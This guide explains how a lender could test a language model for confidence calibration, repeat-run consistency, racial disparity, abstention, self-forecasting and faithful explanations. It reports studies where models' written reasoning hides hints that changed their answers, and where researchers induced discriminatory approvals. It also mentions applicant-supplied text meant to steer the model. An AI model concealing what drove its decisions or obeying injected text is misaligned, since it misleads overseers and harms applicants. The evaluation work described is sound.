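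The narrow vocabulary is still a problem for readers. All nine models mostly used a few moderate terms, such as "somewhat certain", for both precise and imprecise predictions. If a credit memo describes every default estimate as "somewhat certain", a loan officer can't tell from the phrase which estimates are more precise, even if the model uses it consistently. The researchers supplied the predictions, so the results are only indirect evidence about a model's confidence in its own answers.

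### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model gives different answers to the same question about the same file, at most one of them can be right. Counting identical texts would overstate the disagreement, because one answer can have many wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning and calculate

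SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) · ln P(c | x),

where x is the prompt, c is a group of answers with the same meaning, and P(c | x) is the total probability of that group. If the service doesn't return probabilities, the share of sampled answers in each group can replace P(c | x), and this simpler version worked about as well in their tests.

Suppose staff ask the income model ten times for an applicant's monthly pay after tax.

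| Meaning | Example wording | Answers | Share | −share × ln(share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,850 | "Net pay is $2,850 a month" | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| $3,600 | "$3,600" | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| $3,100 | "The applicant takes home $3,100" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.80. It would be zero if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they had ten different meanings. If staff compared wording instead of meaning, ten different wordings of "$2,850" would also give 2.30, but their semantic entropy is zero.

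Farquhar and colleagues grouped two answers together if each implied the other, and used a language model to judge this. The judgment can be wrong. In one of their examples, some answers gave a launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The software treated these as different meanings, so the entropy was high although the answers agreed. A lender would also have to decide whether "$2,850" and "about $2,900" count as one answer.

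Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy computed from ten answers had an average AUROC of 0.79. P(True) scored 0.70, and entropy without grouping and a classifier trained on internal activity were both within 0.01 of that. The researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. In the income check, the model has the payslip, so the lender can't assume that semantic entropy would rank its files as accurately.

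Ten runs per file and the comparisons between answers also take more computation than one run. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reached the same AUROC with 59% of the runs. Its method starts with an estimate of how many meanings the answers to a question usually have, updates that estimate after each run, and gives more runs to questions whose entropy is still unclear. It also uses the probability of each answer's text. If one answer has a probability of 0.95, all other meanings together can have at most 0.05, so a single run is enough to show that the entropy is low.

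Ciosek and colleagues also found that semantic entropy's advantage over P(True) depends on the model. With Llama 2, from 2023, P(True) scored between 0.44 and 0.47 on four datasets, worse than chance. With a 2025 version of Mistral Small, it scored between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with 0.69 to 0.88 for semantic entropy with five runs. Farquhar and colleagues had suggested that P(True) might catch up as models improved.

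### When ten answers share one mistake

Semantic entropy can detect errors that change from run to run. For example, when given the same prompt about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues say the method does not help with errors a model makes consistently, such as a misconception learned from its training text.

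Suppose the model gives the pay before tax, $3,600, in all ten runs. The semantic entropy is zero even though every answer is wrong. Agreement among ten runs is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent reviewers, because the same network reads the same file with the same instructions each time. A confusing payslip layout that causes the mistake in one run will probably cause it in the others.

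Two models with the same 4% error rate can therefore differ in how many errors repetition reveals. A second run will contradict 96% of a model's errors if it slips at random in 4% of its runs, whatever the file, but none of them if it misreads the same 4% of files every time. To find out which case is closer to its own, the lender can take the 20 files it knows the model got wrong, run each one ten times, and see how many of the errors disagreement could have caught.

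The runs must also use a temperature above zero. Otherwise, the ten answers for each file would be identical, and their entropy would be zero whether they were right or wrong.

### Classifiers trained on internal activity

A classifier can estimate confidence from a single run, but staff need access to the values inside the network. That usually means running an open model on the lender's own computers.

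The main risk is that the new files differ from the training examples. Ahdritz and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a lack of knowledge. The classifiers had an AUC above 0.9 on Wikipedia articles, the kind of text they were trained on, and above 0.8 on computer code. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simpler classifier to predict whether an answer was right, and it performed worse when the questions came from a different dataset. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they would get a question right. On new kinds of tasks, the estimates still helped to separate questions the models could answer from those they couldn't, but were poorly calibrated.

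The lender would have a more basic difficulty, because its test contains only 20 wrong answers to learn from. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes classifiers that learn to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activity during one run. Training them doesn't require right answers, so the data can come from repeated runs on files that nobody has checked. These classifiers carried over to new tasks better than classifiers trained directly on accuracy, but they will presumably also miss the consistent errors that semantic entropy misses.

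### Before and after post-training

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), Jiang, Araki and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-2, and found that their probabilities were poorly calibrated on question answering. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported good calibration in much larger base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, and calibration improved with size. Versions trained on human preferences looked miscalibrated. OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, mentioned earlier, fit this pattern.

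Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the damage on several tests by changing the temperature. At temperature 2, for instance, probabilities of 98% for "yes" and 2% for "no" become 87.5% and 12.5%.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues try to explain the difference in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on mathematics and general knowledge, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were not well calibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

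Suppose a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where 70% of its answers agree. Making the most common answer slightly less likely on those questions would lower the training loss, and pretraining tends to make such simple improvements. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower the loss. They assume, without a full proof, that pretraining brings models close to meeting that condition.

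Preference training and reinforcement learning reward good answers instead of matching probabilities to a body of text, so they don't tend to produce calibration as pretraining does. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base version and one trained on example answers were better calibrated than one that had also gone through preference training. Lenders nearly always use post-trained models, so they can't rely on the good calibration results for base models.

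### When the model reasons first

The model can make the adjustment only if it can predict, before its first token, how its final answers will be distributed. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this prediction is usually impossible when a problem takes several steps, and their results are consistent with this. When base models wrote out their working on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of runs reached it. For example, if 30 of 50 runs give the right answer and the rest are scattered, the confidence is 60%, although the most common answer to such questions is right nearly every time.

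Post-trained models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident on school-level problems and overconfident on harder ones. A lender therefore can't correct for the effect of written reasoning by always raising or always lowering the confidence figures.

Written reasoning also makes the probability of the final token misleading. Suppose six in ten runs on a payslip use $2,850 and four use $3,600. Once a run has written "$3,600 is above the $3,000 minimum", the probability that the next token is "yes" may be 99%, but that only shows that the verdict follows from the working. Staff can see the split between the two figures only by repeating the whole run.

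There is less evidence on models trained to reason. The risk-communication study included a small one, DeepSeek-R1-7B, which had a consistency score of only 0.49 when describing certainty and a calibration score of 0.18 for likelihood. That result is weak evidence about much larger reasoning models, and no model in the study had to rate its confidence in its own answers. A lender that uses a reasoning model has to make its own confidence table, with the reasoning settings it will use in daily work, and repeat the test whenever the model or those settings change.

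## Testing whether the answer changes when it should not

The invented lender's staff ran each of the 500 test files only once, so the 96% score does not measure robustness. Four tests can measure it, ordered here from the smallest change to the largest.

| What staff change | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Run the same file again | Share of decisions that change |
| The wording or order of the same facts | Put the bank statements first | Share that change, compared with a plain rerun |
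| A detail that should not matter | Replace the applicant's name | The same, plus who gains and who loses |
| The kind of file | Use payslips from a new payroll company | Error rate, compared with ordinary files |

Only the fourth test requires people to work out the right answers first. In the first three, staff only compare the model's decisions with each other, so the lender can run them on thousands of files for little more than the cost of computing.

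### The decision flip rate

The decision flip rate is the share of files on which two runs give different decisions. If d_i is the decision on file i in the first run and d_i′ the decision in the second,

flip rate = (number of files where d_i ≠ d_i′) / n.

Suppose staff run the 500 files again without changing anything, and the model again gets 480 right.

| | Second run right | Second run wrong |
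|---|---|---|
| First run right | 468 | 12 |
| First run wrong | 12 | 8 |

The decision changed on 24 files, so the flip rate is 4.8%, with a Wilson interval from 3.2% to 7.0%. In a year of 10,000 applications, about 480 people would have received the other answer if the lender had run their file again. The accuracy score does not measure this, because two runs with 20 errors each could disagree on no files or on as many as 40.

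*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports a similar result in a real task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 decided twice which of 1,131 records to keep for a literature review, and its decisions differed on 94 of them, or 8.3%. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, the first run found 261 and the second 262, but the first included 14 that the second missed, and the second included 15 that the first missed.

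A useless program that answers "yes" to every file has a flip rate of zero, so staff should also make changes that ought to alter the answer. For example, they can take files with monthly pay of $3,150, lower the figure to $2,850, and count how often "yes" becomes "no".

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A lender that sets the temperature to zero, so that the program always picks the most likely token, can still get different text from the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to changes in how many requests a server handles at once.

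The explanation starts with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits of every result and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it gets 1,234, rounds that to 1,230, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but a large network adds billions of numbers for every token, and the order still affects the last digits.

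A server processes requests from many users in a batch. To keep the chip busy, its software splits long sums into parts, and it may split them differently for a small batch than for a large one. The order of addition can therefore depend on how many people are using the service at that moment. This shifts the score of each token slightly, though it leaks nothing from one user to another. If two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, the shift can swap their order, and the answer then continues from a different token.

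Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every run. At the next token, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a test with a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests instead of 26.

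Both birthplaces are correct, so the variation is harmless here. But in the income check, the two nearly tied tokens could be "yes" and "no", or the first digits of the pay before and after tax.

The lender also can't count on reproducing an old decision by running the file again. Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, stored the raw outputs of a model that read insurance claims, because runs can differ even at temperature zero. A lender that may have to justify a refusal months later should store its model's outputs too.

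### Repeated runs on financial tasks

In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), Khatchadourian and Franco, who both work at IBM, measured how often five models gave exactly the same output when a task was repeated. The tasks were answering questions about the annual reports of three large US banks, turning a question into a database query, and writing a client message in a fixed format. The researchers ran each combination of model, task and temperature (0 or 0.2) 16 times, for 480 runs in total. The table gives the share of identical outputs.

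| Model | Annual reports, temperature 0 | Database query, temperature 0 | Client message, temperature 0 | Annual reports, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% | 100% | 88% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The numbers in most model names give the size in billions of parameters. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use small models for regulated work, and they label the largest one non-compliant. The evidence is too weak to support this. With 16 runs, a score of 12.5% represents only two runs, and its confidence interval is 3.5% to 36%. For a perfect score, the interval starts at about 81%, so a model that never varied in the test could still vary in almost one run in five.

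The test also required outputs to match character for character, so "The applicant qualifies" and "The applicant is eligible" would count as different even though the decision is the same. None of the three tasks was a credit decision. The researchers devised the compliance tiers themselves, with the top tier for 100% identical output and the bottom for 50% or less, and no regulator has adopted them. Granite, one of the two models with perfect scores, is an IBM product.

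Khatchadourian and Franco attribute the largest model's variation to its architecture and size. The Thinking Machines experiment is evidence against size as the explanation, because a model almost twice as large gave 1,000 identical answers after a change to the software running it. The same model's answers may therefore vary more with one provider than with another.

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, carried out a much larger study with three older OpenAI models, running each task 50 times over 50 days. Two of the models judged whether sentences from company reports were about the future, and they gave the same label in all 50 runs for more than 92% of the sentences. Labels were less consistent when the task was to sort Federal Reserve statements into several classes, and the weaker models' forecasts of company earnings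 varied substantially. GPT-3.5-turbo sorted the Federal Reserve statements more consistently than GPT-4o-mini, even though it was the oldest of the three models.

The models were usually more consistent than human experts. Even on sentences the experts disagreed about, agreement among the models' runs was 97 to 98%. This consistency helps a lender treat similar applicants alike, but it can also hide an unclear rule that disagreement between two underwriters would have revealed.

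Wang and Wang define "G-hacking" as running a generative model several times and reporting only the result one likes. They consider the risk low for most research tasks in finance. In lending, it could happen with borderline applications. If 90% of runs on an application return "no", an employee who runs the model five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one "yes". The lender needs to set a rule in advance for which run counts.

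Newer models still give inconsistent answers to hard questions. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), models analysed simulated market data and decided whether the returns were predictable. Half of the 40 samples contained no pattern, and the other half had one that explained 1% of the variation. Two runs on the same sample reached different conclusions 12% of the time for Opus, the most consistent model, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was far less consistent. Its three runs all agreed on 45% of the samples without a pattern and 15% of those with one, while three coin tosses would all agree 25% of the time. Answers on the lender's clear files should be much more stable than this, but answers on its borderline files may not be.

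Some studies have more reassuring results, mainly because they do not measure whether individual answers change. *QuantEval* (2026), for example, reports that three models' average scores on financial questions varied by less than half a point across three runs. As the literature review showed, an average can stay the same even when some of the answers change.

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model produce each of 6,075 forecasts three times, and about 96% of the variance came from differences between the inputs. The remaining 4% came from differences between runs, which means the typical change from one run to another was about a fifth as large as the overall spread of the forecasts. That change is negligible for a researcher who averages thousands of forecasts, but it could decide the outcome for an applicant close to a cut-off.

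Output drift also occurs when the lender changes models. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), researchers had seven models from seven developers score the same 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, and found that the scores depended partly on the model. Before replacing its model, the lender can run the 500 files through the old and new models and calculate the flip rate. Even if both models score 96%, the flip rate shows how many applicants the change would affect.

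### The same facts in other words

For the second test, staff reword the instructions without changing their meaning, or shuffle the documents in each file. They then compare the share of decisions that change with the share that changed when they reran the files unaltered. Suppose 54 of the 500 decisions change when the bank statements come first. Since 24 changed in the unaltered rerun, the new order accounts for roughly 30 of the 54 changes, or 6% of the files.

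*Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024) tested how consistently three models, including GPT-4, labeled financial texts across repeated runs, different temperatures and different prompts. GPT-4's labels remained similar across runs and temperatures, but changing the prompt reduced agreement for every model. Those models are now far out of date.

Models from 2025 still show some sensitivity to wording. *FinReasoning* (2026) compares scores on a financial research benchmark under an original and a rephrased prompt. GPT-5's score for explaining errors fell from 87.9 to 84.7, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 87.2 to 89.3, reversing their order. Language models grade the answers in this benchmark, so the changes may come partly or entirely from the grading. Either way, a lender shouldn't choose between two models based on a difference of a few points under a single wording.

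*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes a more systematic test. The researchers alter each question in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the answer options or replacing their labels, and make three versions of each alteration. They calculate a consistency score from 0 to 1, where 1 means every version got the same answer. The score can flag wrong answers that change between versions but, like semantic entropy, misses those that stay the same.

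The lender writes the instructions, but applicants supply most of the text in a file. Someone could add text to a document to influence the model rather than a human reader. Staff should check that no text in a submitted document can change the model's task or its rule, and have security specialists test this before launch.

### Two audits with matched mortgage applications

The third test uses matched pairs of applications that differ only in one detail that should not matter. In lending, the most important such detail is race, which the law forbids lenders to use.

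In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications, combining two races with three credit scores. The prompt stated the applicant's race. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates that were 0.35 percentage points higher. Among applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points. The researchers found similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

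They then added a sentence telling the model to use no bias. The 8.5-point approval gap disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell to 0.14 points. A simple instruction can therefore help, but the result also shows how sensitive the model is to wording, and a later edit to the prompt might bring the gap back.

A lender would not normally tell the model an applicant's race, but the file will contain a name. Bowen, Price and colleagues' 2026 slides, also titled *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, give results for applications in which only the name indicated race. The approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest rate gap to 0.10 points. When only the applicant's city indicated race, approvals showed no clear gap, but interest rates were still 0.06 points higher for cities with a large Black population. A test that records only "approve" or "deny" could miss such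 a difference.

Tripathy and Buckmann gave 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Google's Gemma-3-12B. The applications in each pair also differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3% of applications with names associated with white Americans and 27.1% of applications with names associated with Black Americans. Its decisions differed in 22 pairs, a flip rate of 1.5%. It approved only the application with the white-associated name in 12 of those pairs, and only the one with the Black-associated name in the other 10.

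If race played no part, each of these 22 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of 12 to 10 would be ordinary. A lender can apply the same check to its own pairs. If 24 decisions changed and 19 of the changes hurt the same group, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. The number of changes also matters, even if they balance out. In the Gemma test, the program took the answer with the higher score, so random sampling can't explain the 22 differences. At that rate, a new name would change the decision for about 150 of 10,000 applicants.

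The two audits conflict less than their main findings suggest. The 8.5-point gap comes from applications that stated race, so the fair comparison is between the two tests that used names. The gap in those tests was 1.3 points for GPT-4 Turbo (interval about 0.3 to 2.3) and 0.13 points for Gemma (interval about −0.5 to 0.7). A true gap of half a point would fit both intervals. The models and the applications also differed. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approving around nine in ten applications and Gemma about a quarter, so the two audits had different borderline cases. A lender can't take either result as evidence about its own model and files.

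### What amplified differences show

Tripathy and Buckmann also examined Gemma's internal calculations. Gemma processes a text in 48 layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers for each of the two groups of names and subtracted one average from the other. The difference grew from layer to layer but almost vanished in the last one. At the two layers where they compared sizes, it was about 1% as large as the numbers representing a whole application.

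They tested whether this difference could affect a decision, using 32 approved applications with white-associated names. They multiplied the difference by up to 40 and added it to the model's internal numbers partway through the calculation. At the highest multiplier, adding it in certain middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into refusals.

Making the opposite change to approved applications with Black-associated names had little effect. This is evidence against the simplest objection, that any large disturbance would produce refusals. Differences between names from the same group also had much less effect, though this may be partly because those differences were smaller to begin with. The results also varied by model. In Qwen2.5-14B, decisions for Black-associated names changed most easily, and Llama-3.1-8B stopped giving usable answers.

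These reversals are weak evidence of how often race changes a decision in ordinary use. No lender multiplies a model's internal numbers by 40, and at that setting the added part is about 40% as large as the representation of the whole application. When the difference had its natural size, as it does in ordinary use, the approval rates were almost equal. For a lender that uses the same model with the same prompt on similar files, the 1,500 pairs are better evidence.

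The experiment suggests that the model still carries information related to race, and that its equal treatment depends on later steps that keep this information from affecting the answer. A change that disrupts those steps could therefore lead to unequal treatment. Tripathy and Buckmann tested two kinds of change that a lender might make. In the first, another model searched for instructions that would widen the gap in approval rates between applicants with white-associated and Black-associated names, without openly asking for discrimination. The strongest result was 38% approval for white-associated names and 10% for Black-associated ones, and the weakest was 20% and 18%. In the second, they retrained fewer than 6,000 of the model's 12 billion parameters to refuse applicants with Black-associated names, which was enough to create a large and consistent gap.

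In both cases, the researchers were trying to produce bias. A lender's routine edits are much less likely to do so, but nobody can rule that out by auditing the old prompt, so staff should repeat the matched-pair test after every change to the instructions or the model. Tripathy and Buckmann would also have auditors examine the model's internal numbers, which requires access that providers of closed models don't normally give.

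### Files unlike the test set

Distribution shift means that the files in daily use differ from those in the test. The flip rate can't measure its effect, because a new kind of file is not another version of an old one. Staff have to work out the right answers for some of the new files and compare the model's error rate on them with its error rate in the test.

Suppose a new payroll company starts producing payslips for many local employers and prints pay before tax where other companies print pay after tax. Staff check 100 of these files and find 11 errors. The interval for this error rate runs from 6% to 19%, which is above the 4% measured on the original files. If a tenth of all applications have the new payslips, the overall error rate rises from 4% to 4.7%, which adds 70 wrong answers and $70,000 in costs a year.

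The lender can look for such weaknesses before launch. Staff can write the instructions using files from some employers and test them on files from others, or keep back the most recent month of applications for the final test. They can also prepare a few dozen files of the kinds they expect to see more often, such as weekly statements from delivery platforms or income in a foreign currency. Some of these files may not contain enough information to answer the question, and for those staff should count a confident "yes" or "no" as an error.

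A new rule can cause the same problem with ordinary files. If the lender raises its minimum monthly income from $3,000 to $3,200, the answer should change only for applicants who earn at least $3,000 but less than $3,200. Staff can run the same files under both versions of the rule and look for decisions that wrongly changed or wrongly stayed the same. Errors are likely to be more common if the new rule is unusual.

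Staff can only prepare test files for changes they foresee. To catch other changes, they can run a sample of each month's new files twice and track how often the answer changes. If that rate rises from 5% to 10%, something about the files or the service has probably changed. Staff can run this check without knowing the right answers. A steady rate is less informative, because the model may be misreading every new payslip in the same way.

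## Testing what the model knows about itself

A lender could skip much of this testing if the model reported its weaknesses accurately. Staff at the invented lender could just ask it whether a file is complete, how often it misreads seasonal workers' payslips, and why it recommended a refusal. Answering these questions takes three different abilities, and each needs its own test.

| Ability | Example | Test |
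|---|---|---|
| Knowing whether it has the answer | The model reports that a payslip is missing | Remove a payslip from some files and count the reports |
| Predicting its own success | The model forecasts that it will get 97% of files right | Compare the forecast with measured accuracy |
| Reporting why it gave an answer | The model attributes a refusal to low income | Raise the income in the file and run it again |

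A model that correctly reports a missing payslip may still fail to explain accurately why it refused a loan. The text it received shows whether the payslip is missing, but the calculation behind the refusal takes place inside the network, and no document in the file describes it.

### Familiar names

Some networks contain a signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites two studies of this signal. In one, from 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a pattern of activity, on by default, that pushes the model towards declining questions about a person. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates a second pattern that suppresses the first, so the model answers. With an unknown name, the first pattern stays on. When the researchers artificially activated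 the second pattern for an unknown person, the model made up an answer.

The signal depends on whether the name is familiar, not on whether the model can supply the fact the user wants. Suppose a loan officer asks when a large bank opened a particular branch. The bank's familiar name may be enough to make the model answer, even if the date never appeared in its training text. A lender that tests the model only on obscure firms would miss such errors.

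### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out essential information. One, for example, asks for a dog's dose of a medicine prescribed per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. The researchers made some of these incomplete questions by taking mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. A lender could create a similar test by removing a payslip from a loan file.

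A reply counted as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed doubt or pointed out what was missing. The share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained ranged from nearly all in one dataset to almost none in a medical one. Model size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. A language model graded the replies and was right on 88% of a sample that people had also graded, so small differences between models mean little.

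Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that reasoning training made abstention worse. The reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions but abstained 24% less on average. They often invented information that was missing from the questions, and sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Longer reasoning raised accuracy further but left abstention unchanged or reduced it.

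The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a family of open models, after each stage of post-training. The models abstained less often after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. Because this compares the same model before and after that stage, it comes closer to a controlled experiment on the incentive to guess than a survey of benchmarks does. However, all the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The recent AA-Omniscience results show that some leading models now decline many questions they can't answer, though that test covers facts the model doesn't know rather than documents missing from a file.

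*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved, but fail to reflect this in their answers. A lender could search a model's written reasoning for signs of doubt. When Kirichenko and colleagues did this, they caught more unanswerable questions but also got more false alarms, especially with a model whose training encouraged it to keep questioning itself. A better first step is an instruction that lists the situations in which the model should not answer. The researchers found that such an instruction made models abstain more often without adding many needless abstentions.

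False alarms matter more in daily use than in a balanced test. Suppose staff take 200 complete files and remove a payslip from 100 of them. The model reports a missing payslip in 80 of those 100 files and in 5 of the 100 complete ones, so 94% of its reports are right. If only 5% of real applications lack a payslip, a year's 10,000 files include 500 incomplete ones and 9,500 complete ones. At the same rates, the model would report 400 real gaps and 475 false ones, so fewer than half of its reports would be right. It would still answer "yes" or "no" on the other 100 incomplete files.

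### Forecasting success before starting

If a model could predict which loan files it would get wrong, the lender could send them straight to a person. Most of the evidence on such predictions comes from programming, where software can check whether the model succeeded.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting any of them. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at ranking the tasks they could solve above those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models improved from one version to the next.

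In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 if the model solved a task and charging $1 if it failed. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that perfectly predicted its own successes would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

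By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its earnings rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and earned roughly nothing. The models' choices were reasonable given their forecasts, so the losses came from overoptimistic forecasts. Even Sonnet 3.5 gained mainly by declining more contracts and got no better at telling good ones from bad. A lender that adds past mistakes to the instructions may likewise get a more cautious model that still can't identify the difficult files.

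Newer models are overconfident too. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some AI agents forecast a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a test on command-line tasks, the average forecast exceeded the success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 points for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps were 15 and 41 points.

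Studies disagree about when to ask a model how confident it is. Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts made before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than a review of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. The best-calibrated estimates came from telling the model to look for bugs in its work. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. But in *Last Step Matters* (2026), confidence was informative only near the end, when it rose by an average of 15 points in successful attempts and fell by an average of 6 in failed ones. A lender can collect estimates before and after the model works on its test files, then use whichever set better separates correct answers from errors.

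A lender should ask the model about each file rather than about the task in general, since a single forecast would hide the higher error rate on applicants with irregular pay. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that a model's rating of its own skill at a described task is a comparatively unreliable guide to its results. Its answers on individual cases are more useful, because models tend to be more accurate where they give more extreme risk scores. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), researchers asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, and nearly all of the models wrote factual questions that they could clearly answer.

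### Describing a calculation

A model can give a correct answer and then a false account of how it got there. The clearest example comes from the same Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel calculations, one to estimate the sum and the other to find its last digit, and combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and adding the tens.

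This is probably because the model learned to add and to describe addition separately. Training adjusted the network until its sums came out right, using whatever internal method worked. The model learned to describe addition from text in which people explain how they add. Text about lending also contains many standard reasons for refusing a loan, such as high debt or a short time in a job, and a model can repeat one of these regardless of what led to its own answer.

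With larger decisions, researchers usually can't trace the whole calculation, so they plant an influence and check whether it appears in the model's explanation. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the first option was always correct. The models then favored the first option in new questions, but their explanations rarely included the pattern.

Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. Researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that claimed to give the answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they concluded that it had used the hint. They then checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may not apply to a lender's model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026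 overview, still cites the finding and reports mixed evidence on whether models can access their own inner states.

The hint test detects omissions, but it doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning had no effect. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, reasoning that the model writes before its answer can still influence that answer.

The lender can run its own version by adding an irrelevant note to each file, for example that a branch manager expects a refusal. Suppose 64 of 500 decisions change with the note and 24 change in a plain rerun without it. The note accounts for roughly 40 changes. If the model mentions the note in 10 of the changed files, it disclosed the influence in at most about a quarter of those 40 cases.

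### Evidence for limited introspection

A model introspects when its report about itself draws on its internal state and not only on general knowledge about models. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested for this by comparing how well models predicted their own answers and one another's. A typical question gave the model a prompt and asked what the second character of its answer would be. The model had to reply at once, without writing the answer first, and the researchers then ran the prompt to check.

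Without training, models predicted their own behavior about as accurately as they would have by always guessing the most common response. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behavior raised its accuracy on new kinds of prompts from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers then trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 3.1 70B from examples of Llama's behavior. Llama, trained on the same number of examples, was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting itself, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. This suggests that Llama used information about itself that the examples did not contain. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks, and models had trouble predicting properties of longer outputs such as stories.

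Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, changed a model's internal state directly. He recorded the model's internal numbers for a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to the model's internal numbers during a different conversation, in which he told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection and named the right concept, and did so before the word had appeared in its output.

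Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and place in the network. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The same injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which is evidence against a simple bias towards agreeing. Opus 4 did about equally well, and the other models mostly did worse.

These are real successes, but the model failed four times in five under the most favorable conditions. Lindsey also warns that researchers can verify only the detection and the name of the concept. When the model added that an injected thought felt "overly intense", it may have made that up. A model's explanation of a credit decision could likewise name one correct factor and invent other details.

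### Evidence against it

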